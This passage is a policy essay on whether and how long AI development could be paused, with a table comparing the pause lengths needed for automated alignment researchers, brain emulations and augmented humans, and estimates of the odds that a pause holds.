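A company that pauses alone can delay dangerous AI only by the length of its lead. If its closest rival is three months behind, a year's pause gains at most three months, and the rival may be less careful. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He does not say there what evidence would persuade it. Instead of a pause, he proposes laws to slow development, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

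Governments have so far agreed on much less than a pause. Amodei mentions a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that recommends outside evaluators. A hotline may help governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

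### How long a pause each route needs

The table uses the lead times from earlier sections and assumes that dangerous AI would arrive in 20 months, as in the example. It also assumes that alignment needs ten years of research in which each step depends on the one before. Emulations work five times as fast as people, automated researchers finish projects twice as fast, and augmented people work no faster. The table assumes that the emulations' research consists only of thinking, and it leaves out anything other researchers achieve while they wait.

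| Route | Pause before the researchers can start | Pause to finish ten years of research |
|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers | none | 3.3 years |
| Emulations built with AGI's help | 7 to 20 months | 2.6 to 3.7 years |
| Emulations built without AGI's help | at least 19 years | at least 21 years |
| Children selected as embryos today | 18 years | 28 years |
| Genetically engineered children | 18 to 28 years | 28 to 38 years |

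The two routes that need only a few years, AGI-assisted emulation and automated researchers, also need AI systems that are already close to dangerous. Emulation would require the pause to hold while AGI exists, and people would have to trust the AGI enough to let it design scanners and brain models. Automated researchers could work during the pause, but Carlsmith notes that holding back capabilities also deprives safety researchers of more capable AI help. In the formula, a pause adds years but stops *a* from rising.

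The kind of pause also matters. Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down large computer clusters would stop most automated research and emulations that need 20,000 chips each, but not augmentation. Continuing emulation and automated research would require rules that restrict what companies do with their chips, as Dean and Larsen propose, and such rules are harder to enforce than a shutdown. IFP, a think tank in Washington, suggests applying them only after automated research crosses a risk threshold, and then moving resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI. This would avoid slowing harmless research, but people would have to measure the risk correctly and in time.

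Long pauses are also less likely to hold. If a pause had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of lasting the 3.3 years that automated researchers need, but only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting the 28 years that augmentation needs. For a pause to have even odds of lasting 28 years, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be below 2.5 per cent.
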